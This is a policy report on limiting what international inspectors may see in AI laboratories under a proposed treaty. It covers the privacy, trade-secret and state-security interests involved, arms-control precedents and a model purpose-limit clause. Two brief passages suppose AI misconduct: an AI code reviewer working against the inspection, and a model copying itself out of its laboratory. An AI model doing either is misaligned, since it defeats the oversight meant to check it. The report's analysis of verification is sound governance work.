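# Privacy and intellectual-property limits on inspector access to AI laboratories under an international agreement

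## What inspectors would ask to see, and whose interests are at stake

Several research groups have proposed international agreements that would forbid or limit some kinds of artificial-intelligence research, though none is in force. States that distrust one another would want to check compliance. Inspectors would do this as employees of a verification authority, the international body that determines whether each party keeps the agreement. Inspectors at a nuclear plant can measure uranium, but inspectors of AI research would mostly read, because the evidence is in experiment logs, source code, staff messages, employment histories and what appears on researchers' screens. The same material exposes private lives, trade secrets and information of military value. Limits on inspector access are the rules that determine which of this material inspectors may see, in what form, and for what use.

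### A draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a detailed treaty, article by article, with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose researchers argue that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. They want to halt work towards such AI until it can be done safely. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist and describe their numerical limits as guesses.

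The draft puts an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, above a Coalition Technical Body that serves as the verification authority. It sets two main kinds of restriction, and one is on computing power. Training, the computation that sets a model's internal parameters, would be illegal above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and be unrestricted below that. Any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia data-centre processors that together cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

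The other main part of the agreement is control of research. Article VIII covers training methods that would greatly raise a model's abilities or cut the computation it needs, methods for training across scattered sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A Research Controls division would sort this work into banned and controlled research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper on how to check these limits, uses clearer terms: "restricted" research is prohibited, while "controlled" research is lawful but monitored because it is close to the prohibited kind.

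The number of people monitored depends on where that line is drawn. *Article VIII* on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a version of the same article that covers more research. It includes all research on approaches to AI other than machine learning, and any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier models. Under both versions, each state must open all controlled research to review. Inspectors would therefore read the records of many people doing lawful work.

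### Why watching the chips is not enough

Chips are bulky, expensive and made by few companies, so they are the natural thing to monitor. But better methods let developers do more with each chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years (log 100 ÷ log 3), and would then fall below the reporting threshold.

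Finding better methods doesn't always require many chips either. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind two openly released models, Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All 36 concern pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from very large datasets. For each innovation, he added up the computation in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was developed in experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

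This finding is awkward for the draft agreement because about half of these innovations need no more than half the hardware that the draft would let anyone own unmonitored. Scher, who relies on Barnett's figure, considers clusters of this size "effectively undetectable".

The figure needs some care because Barnett co-authored the draft, although others can check his catalogue against the published papers. He counted only experiments that researchers reported, so failed attempts are missing, and he had no access to methods that companies keep secret. The amount of hardware used to develop new innovations was also growing by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, which ought to be detectable through chip monitoring. However, researchers under a cap would have a strong incentive to use less.

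Scher points out that many ideas which work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone serious about a new method must eventually test it on a big cluster. Chip monitoring is most likely to catch the work at that stage. When a few people are still trying an idea on a few machines, the evidence is mainly in documents and in what people know.

### The mechanisms that open a laboratory's files

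Scher lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, from rewarding whistleblowers to monitoring chip factories. Six would give inspectors, or their software, access to a laboratory's records and staff.

The mildest option is recordkeeping with disclosure on request. The laboratory keeps an auditable record of its important activities, such as meeting notes, code changes and computing jobs, and hands over the parts inspectors ask for. Scher expects laboratories to accept this more readily than on-site auditors, but rates the evidence as weaker, since the laboratory writes the record itself. Inspectors could compare the record with the products the company releases, or require a cryptographically signed ledger of source code for later audit.

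Code review covers more but can reveal less to people. An AI system screens all of a laboratory's code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents, and reports only findings relevant to compliance. Scher sees difficulties in making sure that the review runs on the right code every time and in being able to trust the reviewing system, which someone might trick and which might itself work against the inspection.

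Resident auditors would work inside selected organisations full time. The precedent is the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at a facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends holding them in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Scher suggests the researcher's own country might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from a foreign interviewer, but it also puts a government official in the room when the researcher may have something to report about that government.

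Search warrants would let inspectors search properties, files and computers, possibly with approval from an international judge accepted by the host state (the state where the laboratory is located). The draft agreement has a related power, the challenge inspection, which requires the host state to open a suspected site within 24 hours if the Executive Council agrees unanimously. The host state must do this up to 20 times a year.

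The last item is employee-monitoring software on work devices. Companies and classified government offices already run similar programs, but oversight by outside inspectors would be new.

Three of the six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also depend on people rather than hardware: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could compromise sensitive information and centralise power. One of their remedies is to confine it to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. That remedy is of little use for checking research, because some innovations may need only eight chips, and an inspector who looks only at large-scale computing would miss them.

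### Four kinds of record

These mechanisms would give inspectors access to four groups of material. A typical laboratory already holds the first three, but the fourth exists only where an employer has installed the software.

| Kind of record | What it contains | What an inspector could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Research records | Source code and its history of changes, experiment logs, training data, research plans, meeting notes | Whether a method is new, and when work on it began |
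| Communications | Email, chat channels, direct messages, comments on colleagues' code | Who asked for the work, and what they meant it to achieve |
| Work histories | Job titles, team assignments, past projects, dates of joining and leaving | Whether people with rare skills have moved to an undeclared project |
| Screen and keystroke capture | Recordings of what a work device displays and what its user types | Whether the other records match what someone actually did |

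Work histories differ from the rest because they can be used to monitor people outside the lab. Article IX of the draft agreement, on verifying the research limits, lists monitoring the employment status of people who once worked on restricted topics or who now work close to them. The version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It* adds their "whereabouts", which would turn an employment register into a system for tracking people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, while about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, so the number of people monitored depends heavily on what counts as working close to a restricted topic.

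Research records may soon contain less information about people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect, and notes that monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring employees. The logs of the AI systems' work would still contain the company's methods.

### Three interests in one message

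Employees, companies and host states each have something to lose when an inspector opens these files.

The employee's interest is privacy. The usual legal term for the information involved is personal data, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a work email, an entry in a door log and a line of code with its author's name attached, even if they contain nothing intimate.

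The company's interest is in protecting its trade secrets. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, information qualifies for protection if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people in the field, has commercial value because it is secret, and is kept secret through reasonable steps by its holder. The last condition gives a laboratory a legal as well as a commercial reason to insist on terms before it opens its files. In AI, the typical trade secret is an algorithmic secret, an unpublished method that makes training or using a model cheaper or better.

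The host state's security interest is in keeping other states from learning anything that would help them attack it, spy on it or overtake it in military technology, such as the identity of a laboratory's military customers or a weakness in the defences around its models. This interest has no agreed boundary comparable to those of the other two, since states generally insist on judging for themselves what their security requires. It can also conflict with the company's interest, as when a laboratory under suspicion wants to show inspectors a file that clears it but its government wants to withhold the file.

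A single chat message can involve all three. Suppose an engineer writes to a colleague, "I'm at the hospital for dialysis until two, can you restart the job? With the new data ordering it should finish in half the time, and the navy wants the model on its network by Friday." The first sentence reveals a medical condition. The second reveals an algorithmic secret, as well as a military customer and its delivery date.

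An inspector looking for restricted research doesn't need the information about dialysis and probably doesn't need the information about the navy, so a filter could remove both with little loss to the inspection. The data ordering is harder to filter. The draft agreement restricts methods that sharply reduce the computation needed for training, and these are also the methods a company most wants to keep secret. Redacting the method would remove the evidence and end the inquiry. Even seeing it may not settle the matter, because the laboratory could have developed it lawfully before the agreement and never published it. To find out, the inspector would need a reliable account of what the laboratory already knew, including its older secrets.

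### How little the proposals say about safeguards

Article IX of the draft has one line on this problem. Reports under the article go to the Executive Council, "keeping as much sensitive information confidential as possible" to protect individuals and states. The article does not state who decides what is possible, or what happens to an inspector who discloses too much. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from intelligence agencies, which divide information into compartments and forbid recipients to pass it on without the originator's consent, but the article includes neither practice.

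Article IV of the draft, which covers large training runs, gives the authority's staff supervised access to code and data. It requires that access to be logged and the material to be protected against copying, and it forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of the facility. The draft therefore protects a training run more precisely than it protects a researcher's interview or employment record. Its protections also weaken once information has left the laboratory, because Article X bars the authority from withholding any information from the United States and China.

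In his later paper, which the institute presents as early work, Scher names surveillance overreach, security leakage, political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the major risks of the mechanisms he lists. He leaves the design of usable safeguards to future work. For declared laboratories, he favours automated checks that protect privacy and security by default and bring in a human reviewer only when needed, though he does not define when that would be.

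## What exposed laboratory information is worth to rivals and states

Whoever drafts the access rules needs to estimate roughly what each kind of laboratory information would be worth to a rival or a state. Otherwise, the rules are likely to protect every file equally, which either shuts inspectors out or wastes effort on information nobody would steal. The value depends on how large the information is, how easily a person can carry it away, how long it stays useful (its shelf life), and whether a state could use it militarily. The entries below are rough judgements, which a laboratory would replace with its own figures.

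| Information | Size | Ease of carrying away | Shelf life | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes for a large model | Needs a drive or a network link | Months, until better models appear | High for anyone with chips to run them |
| Algorithmic secrets | A sentence to a few pages | Memory is enough | Until rivals find the same method | High, but only with chips and skilled staff |
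| Training data | Tens of terabytes or more | Hard for the data, easy for a list of sources | Years, if the data are rare | Depends on the data |
| Business plans | A few pages | Memory is enough | Until the launch or the deal | Low, apart from defence contracts |
| Security layouts | A drawing or a few pages | Memory is often enough | Until the laboratory changes its defences | High |

Model weights are the parameters set during training. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them, which fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each and take about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Guards can search visitors for drives, and software can cap the data leaving a building. A file showing a laboratory's security layout is tiny compared with the weights, but it makes everything else easier to steal, and a floor plan with names on it can put scientists in danger.

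### Pricing a leak: an invented example

In this invented example, a laboratory finds a method that cuts the computation needed for training by 30 per cent. A full training run costs $1 billion, so the method saves $300 million per run. Three rivals each spend $1 billion a year on training. An inspector sees the method and it leaks, either 6 or 18 months before the rivals would have found it themselves.

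| | Leak 6 months early | Leak 18 months early |
|---|---|---|
| Saving to one rival | $150 million | $450 million |
| Saving to three rivals | $450 million | $1.35 billion |
| Expected cost, if inspection adds a 2 per cent chance of a leak | $9 million | $27 million |

Access rules can change the bottom row. A reading room that halved the chance of a leak would be worth up to $4.5 million in the first case and $13.5 million in the second.

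A laboratory's lead time over its rivals is the hardest number to establish, and the laboratory has an incentive to claim a long one, such as 18 months. An estimator could check the claim against how long the laboratory's earlier methods stayed secret before someone else published them.

The rivals' saving is also only a proxy for the laboratory's loss. The laboratory can still use its method after the leak, but it loses customers to cheaper or better competitors, and that loss could be larger or smaller than the rivals' saving. The rivals might also keep their budgets the same and train bigger models, since each dollar would buy 1.43 times as much effective computation (1 ÷ 0.7). That gain equals about four months of the whole field's progress if efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite.

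Only the risk that inspection adds should count against it. If a spy or a departing employee would have taken the method anyway, the inspector adds less risk than the table suggests. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company yet met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

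A state would value the same leak differently. The draft agreement would make a billion-dollar training run illegal, so the method would lose most of its commercial value while the agreement held, but it would keep its military value. The leak would weaken the agreement as well as the laboratory, because the method would let the 16 H100s that anyone could own unmonitored do the work of about 23.

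### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Many safeguards, such as the draft agreement's ban on carrying data out of a facility, work by preventing copying. Another is view-only access, which lets inspectors read material on the host's premises or equipment but not copy it. Either rule protects weights well, because nobody can memorise 671 billion numbers.

Neither rule protects an instruction such as "show the model the hardest data last", because an inspector who has read it still knows it after leaving. Even learning that some reordering of the data works may be enough for a rival to know which experiments to run, and a log of failed experiments would show it which ones to skip. For secrets this short, the rules have to specify who may read the material and what that person may do afterwards.

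An American prosecution shows that controls on files can fail to stop even ordinary copying. In 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing confidential files on the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. According to the indictment, he pasted text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The case is better evidence of how secrets leave a company than of what they are worth, because prosecutors did not have to prove what a rival would have paid for them.

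### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

A company can insure against a leak or pass on the cost, but a state that fears attack may find no amount of exposure acceptable. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons mainly because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to make the inspected state less safe.

In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but so little of military use that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. The first requirement sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

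The minimum comes from a comparison of what a cheat stands to lose and to gain. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, cheating does not pay when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the deal, which the other side can withdraw. G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. In the model, success also reveals the effort, because the new weapon becomes known.

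With invented values of 100 for S, 400 for G, 5 for k and 0.1 for λ (the chance of quick success), monitoring must catch at least 28 per cent of unfinished efforts. If λ doubles to 0.2, monitoring must catch at least 69 per cent. Faster research therefore requires more intrusive inspection, even when the prize is no bigger.

How much an inspection can expose depends on what other secrets lie near the thing being inspected. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft, where limits would have required inspectors on the ground. The British Admiralty opposed inspection partly because it would have revealed how far Britain's stocks of war material had run down.

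The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that better inspection design can widen the range of terms both sides will accept. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators settled on access to a single missile factory, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

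The model does not cover every obstacle. It leaves out commercial secrets and treats openness as a single quantity, although an inspector may see a lot of one thing and nothing of another. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) puts the question of whether the adversaries want to negotiate at all before the question of monitoring.

### American intelligence and the inspections in Iraq

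After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its inspectors could enter any site without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. The commission relied on governments to lend it experts and equipment.

Gellman (1999) reported in *The Washington Post*, citing documents and unnamed American officials, that the United States had exploited this dependence. UNSCOM eventually installed more than 300 video cameras at weapons and research sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the commission began transmitting the pictures to Baghdad through a chain of radio relays.

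The technicians who built the relays were American intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their forces. Washington did not tell the commission's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, or his successor, Richard Butler. Officials told Gellman they had considered the danger of discrediting arms inspection, but thought discovery was unlikely and the stakes were high enough to justify the risk. One inspector said the commission had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps.

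The commission itself started another eavesdropping operation. According to Time, a defector had described how Iraq's security units moved and hid weapons, and inspectors obtained scanners from Israel to listen to those units. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein. In a press report republished by Global Policy Forum, Scott Ritter, an inspector who ran the programme, said the United States took it over in April 1998 with Butler's approval.

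The evidence is stronger for the scanners than for the hidden antennas. The American government confirmed the scanners in January 1999 but would neither confirm nor deny the antennas. Ekeus doubted that the antennas existed, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart. Vest and Madsen (1999) pointed out that early press accounts disagreed about which agencies took part and what techniques they used.

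Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction of inspectors to an overlap between its weapons secrets and Saddam's personal security. The Special Security Office both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but inspecting them would also have revealed how he was guarded, at a time when Washington was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

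Coe and Vaynman also argue that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is harder to establish because, by their own account, Iraq meant to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and a government trying to remove Saddam might not have been satisfied with a clean report.

Iraq had shut UNSCOM out before the spying revelations appeared, although Vest and Madsen wrote that the revelations killed the commission. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and monitoring on 31 October, according to the Arms Control Association. The commission's staff left in December, just before American and British bombing, and the press reports of spying came out from January 1999. Those reports may have made it harder to send the same body back. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring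 Regime*, a UN panel recommended in 1999 using inspectors employed by the UN wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. The Security Council created a successor to UNSCOM that December.

### The biological weapons protocol

The secrets at risk in Iraq were military, but the biological weapons talks of the 1990s also put commercial secrets at risk, in an industry that resembles AI in some respects. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no way to check compliance. From 1995 its members worked on a protocol that would have added yearly declarations of relevant sites, routine visits to some of them, and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. According to NTI, an American security organisation, the talks required consensus, so the US refusal was enough to block the protocol.

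Drug companies had feared that biological weapons inspections would expose their secrets. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000) was written by people from the industry's trade association, PhRMA, and from the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured stronger inspection. According to American legislation from 1999, quoted in an accompanying note, a single bacterial strain could represent a large share of a company's investment, and losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. A strain is like an algorithmic secret in that a thief can take it unnoticed and a competitor can build on it.

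PhRMA supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected breaches, but it objected to visits made without any allegation, which it thought would endanger secrets and damage the reputation of the plants visited. Both groups wanted managed access for every visit, meaning that the host may cover, redact or limit what inspectors see but must offer another way to answer their question. They also wanted the site's own managers, rather than the government, to decide what to show.

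Several governments had already tried such visits. The United Kingdom's *Report of a visit to a pharmaceutical research facility* (1998) describes one, and by June 1999 the five Nordic countries (1998), Austria (1998), Iran (1999) and Switzerland (1999) had reported on others, mostly at vaccine or biopharmaceutical plants. A trial at a cooperative plant can test whether managers can protect their secrets, but not whether visitors would notice a weapons programme that the host was trying to hide, which was the US government's larger doubt.

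The head of the American delegation set out his government's reasons in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He argued mainly that inspection would not work. Thousands of American sites, perhaps tens of thousands, could do relevant work, and the list kept changing. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

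Mahley argued that the protocol would put trade secrets at risk without any benefit to offset that risk. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market, and its equipment layout can reveal how it saves money. He added that a company using the protocol's protections might seem to have something to hide, and that rivals could exploit the suspicion. He also objected to exposing American biodefence work, to pressure on export controls, and to terms he did not expect the Senate to ratify, but he did not mention the trial visits.

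Commercial secrecy therefore contributed to the US rejection of the protocol but probably did not decide it. If it had, stronger managed access might have met the objection, but Mahley said that no change to the text would help. The US government also went further than the industry had asked. PhRMA had accepted declarations and investigations a year earlier, while the United States rejected both the draft and further negotiation of such an agreement, according to *United States Rejects Protocol* (Rissanen 2001). Mahley's public speech is imperfect evidence, though, because it would not reveal private lobbying.

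Critics disputed the reasoning. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the decision "a huge mistake". In a memorandum, Dando and Pearson wrote that declarations would not require disclosure of commercial secrets and would cover only tens of sites in a developed country. Mahley was counting every site capable of the work, so his figure and theirs may both be right. The small number of declared sites makes the threat to trade secrets look modest, but it also supports Mahley's point that most places where a violator could work would escape routine visits.

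After the refusal, the convention's members did not formally discuss verification again for 20 years, according to UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute. A working group was still preparing its report in 2026.

### Whether AI laboratories leave room for a deal

Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that enough access can always expose cheating, so only the danger of that access can prevent a deal. Mahley claimed that in biology no amount of access would be enough. An agreement to inspect AI laboratories could fail either because the access is too dangerous or because it cannot expose cheating.

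A deal could work partly because inspectors can examine software selectively. A program can search a laboratory's entire code for one feature and report only whether it is there, much as the sensor at the missile factory did. Private companies also run most of the leading laboratories, so inspectors would be near fewer military secrets than at an arms plant. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme would combine monitoring hardware with a jointly checked data centre that analyses sensitive material without revealing it.

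The case against is strongest for research. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to become more intrusive when the restricted activity is small, quick, spread over many sites or hard to distinguish from lawful work, and AI research can be all of these. If eight chips are enough to develop a new method, the number of possible sites may be closer to Mahley's count of biology laboratories than to the number of missile factories. The missile sensor could also recognise a banned weapon by its physical characteristics, but a program searching for a banned training method has to analyse what the method does, and the program's report may reveal the secret.

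Technical remedies are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade checks built into or attached to chips until research on those checks advances. Methods that need little preparation, such as interviews, rely on people, who remember what they learn. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work. They call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study.

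Limits on large training runs therefore have a better chance of meeting both requirements than limits on research. For research, success depends largely on whether inspectors can get narrow answers without reading widely, and on when they read. In the invented example, if an inspector saw the method a year later, the secret would have 6 months of life left instead of 18, so a leak would do two-thirds less damage. But the delay would also give a violator a year to finish the work.

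## Writing the purpose limit and giving it force in national law

A purpose limit allows inspectors to collect and use information only to decide whether the parties have kept the agreement. The other safeguards depend on it, because nobody can say whether a request is excessive without knowing what the inspector is trying to find out. The limit also needs force in national law, because a treaty clause binds governments towards one another but may not stop a prosecutor in one of them from using what an inspector saw.

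The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked under a purpose limit since the 1970s. Under its standard inspection agreement, INFCIRC/153 (*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*), states accept inspection "for the exclusive purpose of verifying" that they have not diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. That purpose is narrow because inspectors can count and weigh the material. An AI agreement would restrict activities, so its drafters would have to define the purpose in more detail.

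### Drafting the clause in five steps

Drafters could start by listing the obligations that inspectors are there to check. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, Article IV caps training runs, including a cap of 10^23 operations on further training of older models, and monitored runs may use only techniques on an official list. Under Article VIII, the authority classes some research as controlled and some as prohibited (Scher's later paper calls the prohibited class "restricted research"). The parties must open controlled research to review, prevent prohibited research, and give no help to prohibited research elsewhere, for example by funding, teaching or publishing it. The clause should cite these two articles rather than Article I, a general promise to avoid activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because someone could describe almost any AI work that way.

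The next step is to turn each obligation into questions that an inspector may ask. Each example below is paired with a closely related question that the clause should exclude.

| Obligation | Permitted question | Excluded question |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above the limit | Did any run at this site exceed 10^24 operations? | What does the laboratory pay for its computing? |
| Only approved techniques in monitored runs | Did this run use a technique that is not on the list? | Which listed technique gave the best results? |
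| No restricted research | Did this team test a restricted method after the agreement took effect? | Which of its methods does the laboratory value most? |
| No help for restricted research elsewhere | Did anyone here send restricted results to another group? | Which members of staff disagree with the agreement? |

The questions about research are only as precise as the definition of restricted research, which would change over time. Under the draft, the authority's director-general could change it immediately if delay posed a security risk, and the change would last 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. If the clause always applied the latest definition, inspectors could go back through years of work that had been lawful each time the definition changed. Drafters could prevent this by requiring inspectors to judge work under the definition in force when the researchers did it.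 Inspectors could still ask whether a laboratory had stopped work that had become illegal.

Drafters then list the permitted uses. Inspectors need the information to answer the question, justify any request for further access and report what they find. The parties need it as evidence if they dispute the finding, and auditors need it to check the inspectors. The authority will probably also want to use it to improve its own methods. Recording how long inspections take for this purpose is harmless, but building a library of every laboratory's code is not.

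A list of permitted uses already excludes everything else, but an express list of forbidden uses is harder to argue around. It should cover at least five:

- **Commercial benefit.** This includes an inspector who buys shares because of something in an experiment log, as well as one who passes a method to a competitor.
- **Intelligence.** American eavesdropping under cover of the UN inspections in Iraq is reason enough for this ban.
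- **Immigration control.** Work histories can reveal nationality and visa status. The ban needs exceptions, because the draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and contemplates visa bans as a penalty for violations.
- **Unrelated prosecution.** Staff who expect inspectors to report minor offences will keep their conversations off the record.
- **Training AI models.** A model trained on a laboratory's records may reproduce parts of them, and deleting the records later would not remove them from the model. An authority that needs examples for its software could invent them or ask the owner's consent.

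The last step is to set deletion dates. An inspector's working notes are useful until the finding is final, while the finding may help a later inspection. Deleting everything quickly would destroy the evidence a laboratory needs to prove a leak. Under the American law on chemical weapons inspections, a company must give the government a year's notice before bringing the main kind of claim over a stolen secret. The access log, a tamper-evident record of what each inspector opened, when and why, must therefore be kept for well over a year.

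The finished clause could be short. The time limits in this version are invented.

> 1. The verification authority may collect and use information only to decide whether a party has met its obligations under Articles IV and VIII.
> 2. Each request must name the question in Annex A that the information would help to answer.
> 3. Recipients may use the information only to answer that question, request further access, report a finding, resolve a dispute about the finding, or audit the inspection.
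> 4. Except as listed in Annex B, nobody may use the information for commercial benefit, intelligence, immigration control, prosecution of an unrelated offence, or training an AI model.
> 5. The authority must delete working notes 90 days after a finding becomes final, access logs after five years, and findings after ten, unless a dispute is still open.
> 6. These limits bind everyone who receives the information, including governments.

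### How "AI safety" would let everything in

If the first line instead allowed any use that "promotes AI safety", the laboratory would have little basis for refusing a request, since almost any fact about an AI company has some bearing on safety. The engineer's message about dialysis would be relevant because an ill engineer might make mistakes, the navy contract because military AI may be dangerous, and the laboratory's finances because a company short of money might spend too little on safety. The forbidden uses could be justified in the same way. An immigration office could ask for the nationality of every researcher on the ground that a foreign spy might steal a model.

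European regulators have rejected similar wording. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the European Union's data-protection authorities, published an opinion on purpose limitation in 2013. The opinion gave "IT-security purposes" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague without more detail.

A narrow clause will leave out some dangers, because its drafters will not foresee them all. For instance, an inspector might discover that a lawful model had copied itself out of the laboratory, when none of the questions listed in the clause covers this. A stated exception for such cases is better than a wider purpose for every inspection.

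### What the authority passes to governments

The sixth line of the model clause conflicts with Article X of the draft agreement. That article requires the authority to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The authority "does not filter or withhold information from the U.S. and PRC". The two governments would use the material in their own verification efforts, which would build on their existing intelligence services. A ban on intelligence use could hardly work under this arrangement, because the same agencies would be checking compliance and collecting secrets.

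Other passages of the draft are more protective. Article X also requires the authority to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors on a challenge inspection may give the Executive Council only information pertinent to the agreement. But the Council's two initial members would receive the authority's full file. The restriction on inspectors therefore works only if they leave out irrelevant material before anything reaches the authority.

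The conflict is most dangerous for whistleblowers. The draft allows the authority to disclose their identities only when strictly necessary, but the rule on sharing, read literally, would require the authority to send Beijing the name of a Chinese engineer who had reported a secret Chinese project.

Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)* takes the opposite approach. The agency must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may not publish what it learns or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two narrow exceptions. It may give specific information to its 35-state Board of Governors and to staff who need it for their inspection duties, but only as far as the agency's work requires. It may also publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree. The safeguards rules in IAEA (2026)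 also bind individual staff, who may disclose a secret only to the Director General and to colleagues the Director General has authorised.

Scher and colleagues cite paragraph 5 as a precedent for Article X, but they quote only the duty to take precautions and not the ban on telling other states, which comes next.

They do have a reason to depart from it. The United States and China would be relying on the authority's findings for their security, and neither would readily trust a body that might be hiding evidence. A judgment about whether a training method is new is also harder to repeat than an IAEA measurement of uranium, which a second inspector can check by weighing the same material. But unfiltered sharing would win the two powers' trust by putting everyone else at a disadvantage. A French or British laboratory would be giving its methods to the home governments of its largest competitors,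 and France or Britain might stay out for that reason alone.

A compromise would be to send both governments the finding, the question it answers and an account of how inspectors reached it. If either government disputed the finding, a few of its analysts could read the evidence at the laboratory under view-only access. They might remember a short secret, but letting a few named people read the evidence is less risky than giving two intelligence services permanent copies.

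The European Union's experience suggests that a purpose limit can control only some uses of shared information. The European Commission, which enforces the Union's competition law, shares some company information with national authorities. In a 1992 case about Spanish banks (Lexploria), the European Court of Justice ruled that those authorities may not use companies' unpublished replies to the Commission as evidence. They may still open their own inquiry because of what they have read, since the court did not expect them to suffer "acute amnesia". In 1996, a lower EU court (BAILII) ruled that, in light of the Commission's duty to cooperate with member states, the same purpose rule did not keep the Commission's documents out of national courts altogether. The United States and China have no common court like the one these authorities all answer to.

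### Other wrongdoing that inspectors come across

Inspectors who read a company's files will sometimes find evidence of a breach they were not sent to investigate. In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), Dow, a chemical company, objected that the Commission had used information from an investigation of one sector to open an inquiry into another. The European Court of Justice held that the Commission may use what inspectors find only for the purpose stated in the inspection order. But if inspectors come across signs of a different breach by chance, the Commission may open a new inquiry to check whether it occurred.

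This rule gives authorities an incentive to send inspectors in for one thing and tell them to look out for another. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Commission had ordered an inspection of the German railway company over the supply of electricity for trains. Before the inspection, officials told the inspectors about a separate complaint against a subsidiary that ran freight terminals, and the inspectors found documents related to that complaint. The court annulled the two later inspection orders concerning the subsidiary because, given the briefing, the inspectors had not found the documents by chance.

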